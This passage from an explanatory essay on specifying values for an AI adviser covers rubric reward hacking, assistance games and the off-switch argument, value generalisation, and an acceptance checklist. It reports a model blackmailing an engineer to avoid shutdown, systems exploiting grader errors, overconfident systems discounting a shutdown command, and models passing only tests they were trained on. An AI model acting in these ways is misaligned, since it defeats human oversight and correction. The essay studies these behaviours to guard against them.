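Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the system can't rely on the same trick every time. For the larger models, this raised the average score on science questions late in training by up to 7 points. But the scores still fell well below their peak, so the method slows over-optimisation without preventing it. Stopping at the peak would have worked better, but finding the peak requires a judge whose scores the system is not training on.

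Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes. One is a grader that gives credit it shouldn't. They checked the criteria that a model had just learned to satisfy against the verdicts of three stronger graders. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader it stayed between 15% and 21%. The mistakes were mostly of three kinds, and each could happen to a criterion such as *explains who gains and who loses from the shorter week*:

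- The reply names the winners but not the losers, and the grader accepts half an answer.
- The reply mentions hospital budgets, and the grader assumes that it meant patients would lose.
- The reply discusses working hours in general, and the grader treats the right topic as the right content.

The other cause is the rubric itself. In the medical test with the better grader, three judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, training improved completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

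Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the criteria may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward including something, and less than 9% on criteria that reward avoiding something. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead or ramble. They caution that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. Three of the four core criteria on basic income are also about including something. Hitzig and colleagues themselves warn that optimising for CoVal scores could produce long replies that merely tick boxes.

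The ministry could prepare for this while it is still asking people questions, by showing respondents a briefing paper that meets every criterion and asking what is still wrong with it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a score's accuracy among the best replies largely determines how well training on it works. That suggests using strong papers for this question, since respondents can already reject the weak ones.

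### Keeping the system unsure of its goal

Another response to over-optimisation is never to give the system a finished score. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system act together toward a shared goal that only the person knows, and the system has to infer it from what she does. Because its success depends on her real goal rather than her ratings, it gains nothing by fooling her into a good rating. It also has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections.

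Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues extended this in 2017 to whether a system would let someone switch it off. Suppose the adviser could put the shorter week into effect by itself. It estimates a 60% chance that this would suit the respondent, a gain of 10 points, and a 40% chance that it would harm her, a loss of 10.

| What the adviser does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
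| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Announces the plan and lets her switch it off | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The third option is best because she will use the switch only if the plan is bad for her. If she presses it, the adviser learns that it was about to make a mistake, so it has no reason to disable the switch, even though nobody has ordered it not to.

But if she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the third option is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. In general, if the adviser gives its plan a probability *p* of being right, with *p* above one half, it leaves the decision to her only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

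The main objection is that this protection disappears as the system becomes confident, and its confidence may be mistaken. The system whose list of values left out the nurse's concern for patients was 92% sure that she cared most about free time. It would ignore the switch if it estimated that she had more than an 8% chance of deciding wrongly. She would press the switch out of concern for her patients, and the system would treat this as a mistake because that value was missing from its list. Ryan Carey gave formal examples in 2018 in which an error in a system's model of what people value removes its reason to obey a shutdown command.

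An off switch that works whatever the system calculates is the safer main safeguard, with the system's uncertainty about values as a second. Designing the system to always leave room for values it hasn't thought of would help, but somebody has to decide how much room, and a programming error could remove it.

For years, researchers tried assistance games only on very small problems, because planning under uncertainty about someone's goal takes so much computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best joint strategy is intractable in general. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, showed that good strategies can be found in a larger setting. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities.

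A standard learning method failed because most blocks the assistant placed early on were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and the assistant used these predictions to search for helpful actions. To give the assistant a realistic model of a human builder to practise with, they combined recordings of five people with a planning program.

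In a test, human participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

Those participants had a blueprint in front of them. Someone choosing between a shorter working week and a higher income may still be working out what she wants, so the adviser may have no fixed plan to discover. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, using hidden task descriptions as goals and a language model to judge whether the chatbot has completed them. This would remove the incentive to fool the user, but the chatbot could still exploit the judge's mistakes.

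### Whether values carry over to new situations

No specification can list every case, so it matters what a system does in cases the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model acted unethically 22% of the time. Training on thousands of examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

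They then tried examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These worked as well as the best earlier examples with about 1/28 of the text, even though the model had to act rather than advise in the test. The resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment.

So the ministry has a practical reason to record both how the nurse voted and why she wants people on every ward. The evidence is indirect, because the reasons in Anthropic's examples came from Claude and the company's constitution rather than from the public.

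Researchers disagree about when the values have to enter training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that models made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas if the training text expressed a constitution's values from the start, but not if the values were added only partway through. Kutasov and colleagues got large effects from much later training, but with different models and tests.

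Training a model on one value can also change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) mention work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They trained models separately on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, then measured how each model's behaviour changed on 66 values. The similarity between two values' descriptions in words barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the patterns inside the model as it applied each value gave a correlation of 0.45. The wording of a principle is a poor guide to what else training on it will change.

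They also trained a model on 64 sets of six values, then tested whether it kept to those values after they inserted a message that contradicted them, written as if the model had said it. Models trained on values with similar internal patterns tended to keep to them better (correlation 0.43). A model trained on a constitution of popular but unrelated principles may therefore be easier to steer away from them, even if people support every one.

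*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason about whatever principles it is given, using a different random selection from a large pool of people's principles each time. It then tests the model on principles and subjects absent from training. A ministry using such a model could change the principles it supplies without retraining the model.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tailors a model's replies to one person's values, as measured by Schwartz's 57-statement questionnaire. For each new question, the system multiplies how much the person cares about each of 19 values by how relevant that value is to the question, then gives the model only the top two. The replies fitted the person's values better than when the model was given all 19. The method worked least well for the group of values that includes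 wealth and achievement, so an adviser built this way might serve people who want higher incomes less well than others.

### A good specification and a system that follows it

If the adviser recommends unsupervised machines on wards, either the specification doesn't include the nurses' condition or the adviser isn't following it. Scoring the recommendation against the specification usually shows which. If the score is high, the specification or the grader needs correcting. If it is low, the adviser's training has failed, and rewriting the constitution won't fix that.

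OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow its own rules, and gives several reasons. The rules usually describe how the company expects its models to behave within about three months, so training may lag behind. Training can accidentally teach something that conflicts with the rules, and it can't cover every situation that real users create. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI now publishes a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the rules as possible.

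A model may also know the rules without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered more of the constitution also tended to behave better, so they had not simply memorised it. But the models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, which suggests they had not fully adopted the character described to them.

Developers also cannot rely on a test they have trained for. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on situations resembling their blackmail test, the model did better on that test but not on separate checks for other bad behaviour. The ministry should therefore keep its final test cases away from whoever trains the adviser.

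### An acceptance checklist

Before the ministry relies on the specification, it can run four tests and put two arrangements in place for mistakes that the tests miss.

| Check | What the ministry does | When to send the specification back |
|---|---|---|
| **Held-out answers** | It keeps back a fifth of the answers, including every answer to some of the questions, and has the specification predict them | It predicts much less well than people's own answers in an earlier session would |
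| **New respondents** | It asks people who had no part in writing the specification, with enough nurses and non-users of AI to report separately | The average is good but one group's answers fit badly |
| **Unfamiliar cases** | It tries options nobody discussed, such as five shorter days, and has people judge the adviser's highest-scoring papers without seeing the criteria | People prefer papers with lower scores |
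| **Delayed retest** | It asks the original respondents again after six months, without showing them their earlier answers | Many have changed their minds and stand by their new reasons |
| **Route for appeal** | It publishes the criteria behind each recommendation and names an official who must answer objections and can change the text | In a trial run, outsiders find a deliberate mistake but can't get it corrected |
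| **Date for revision** | It sets a date within a year, and an earlier one if the law changes or a new model replaces the adviser | The specification would stay in force if nobody reviewed it |
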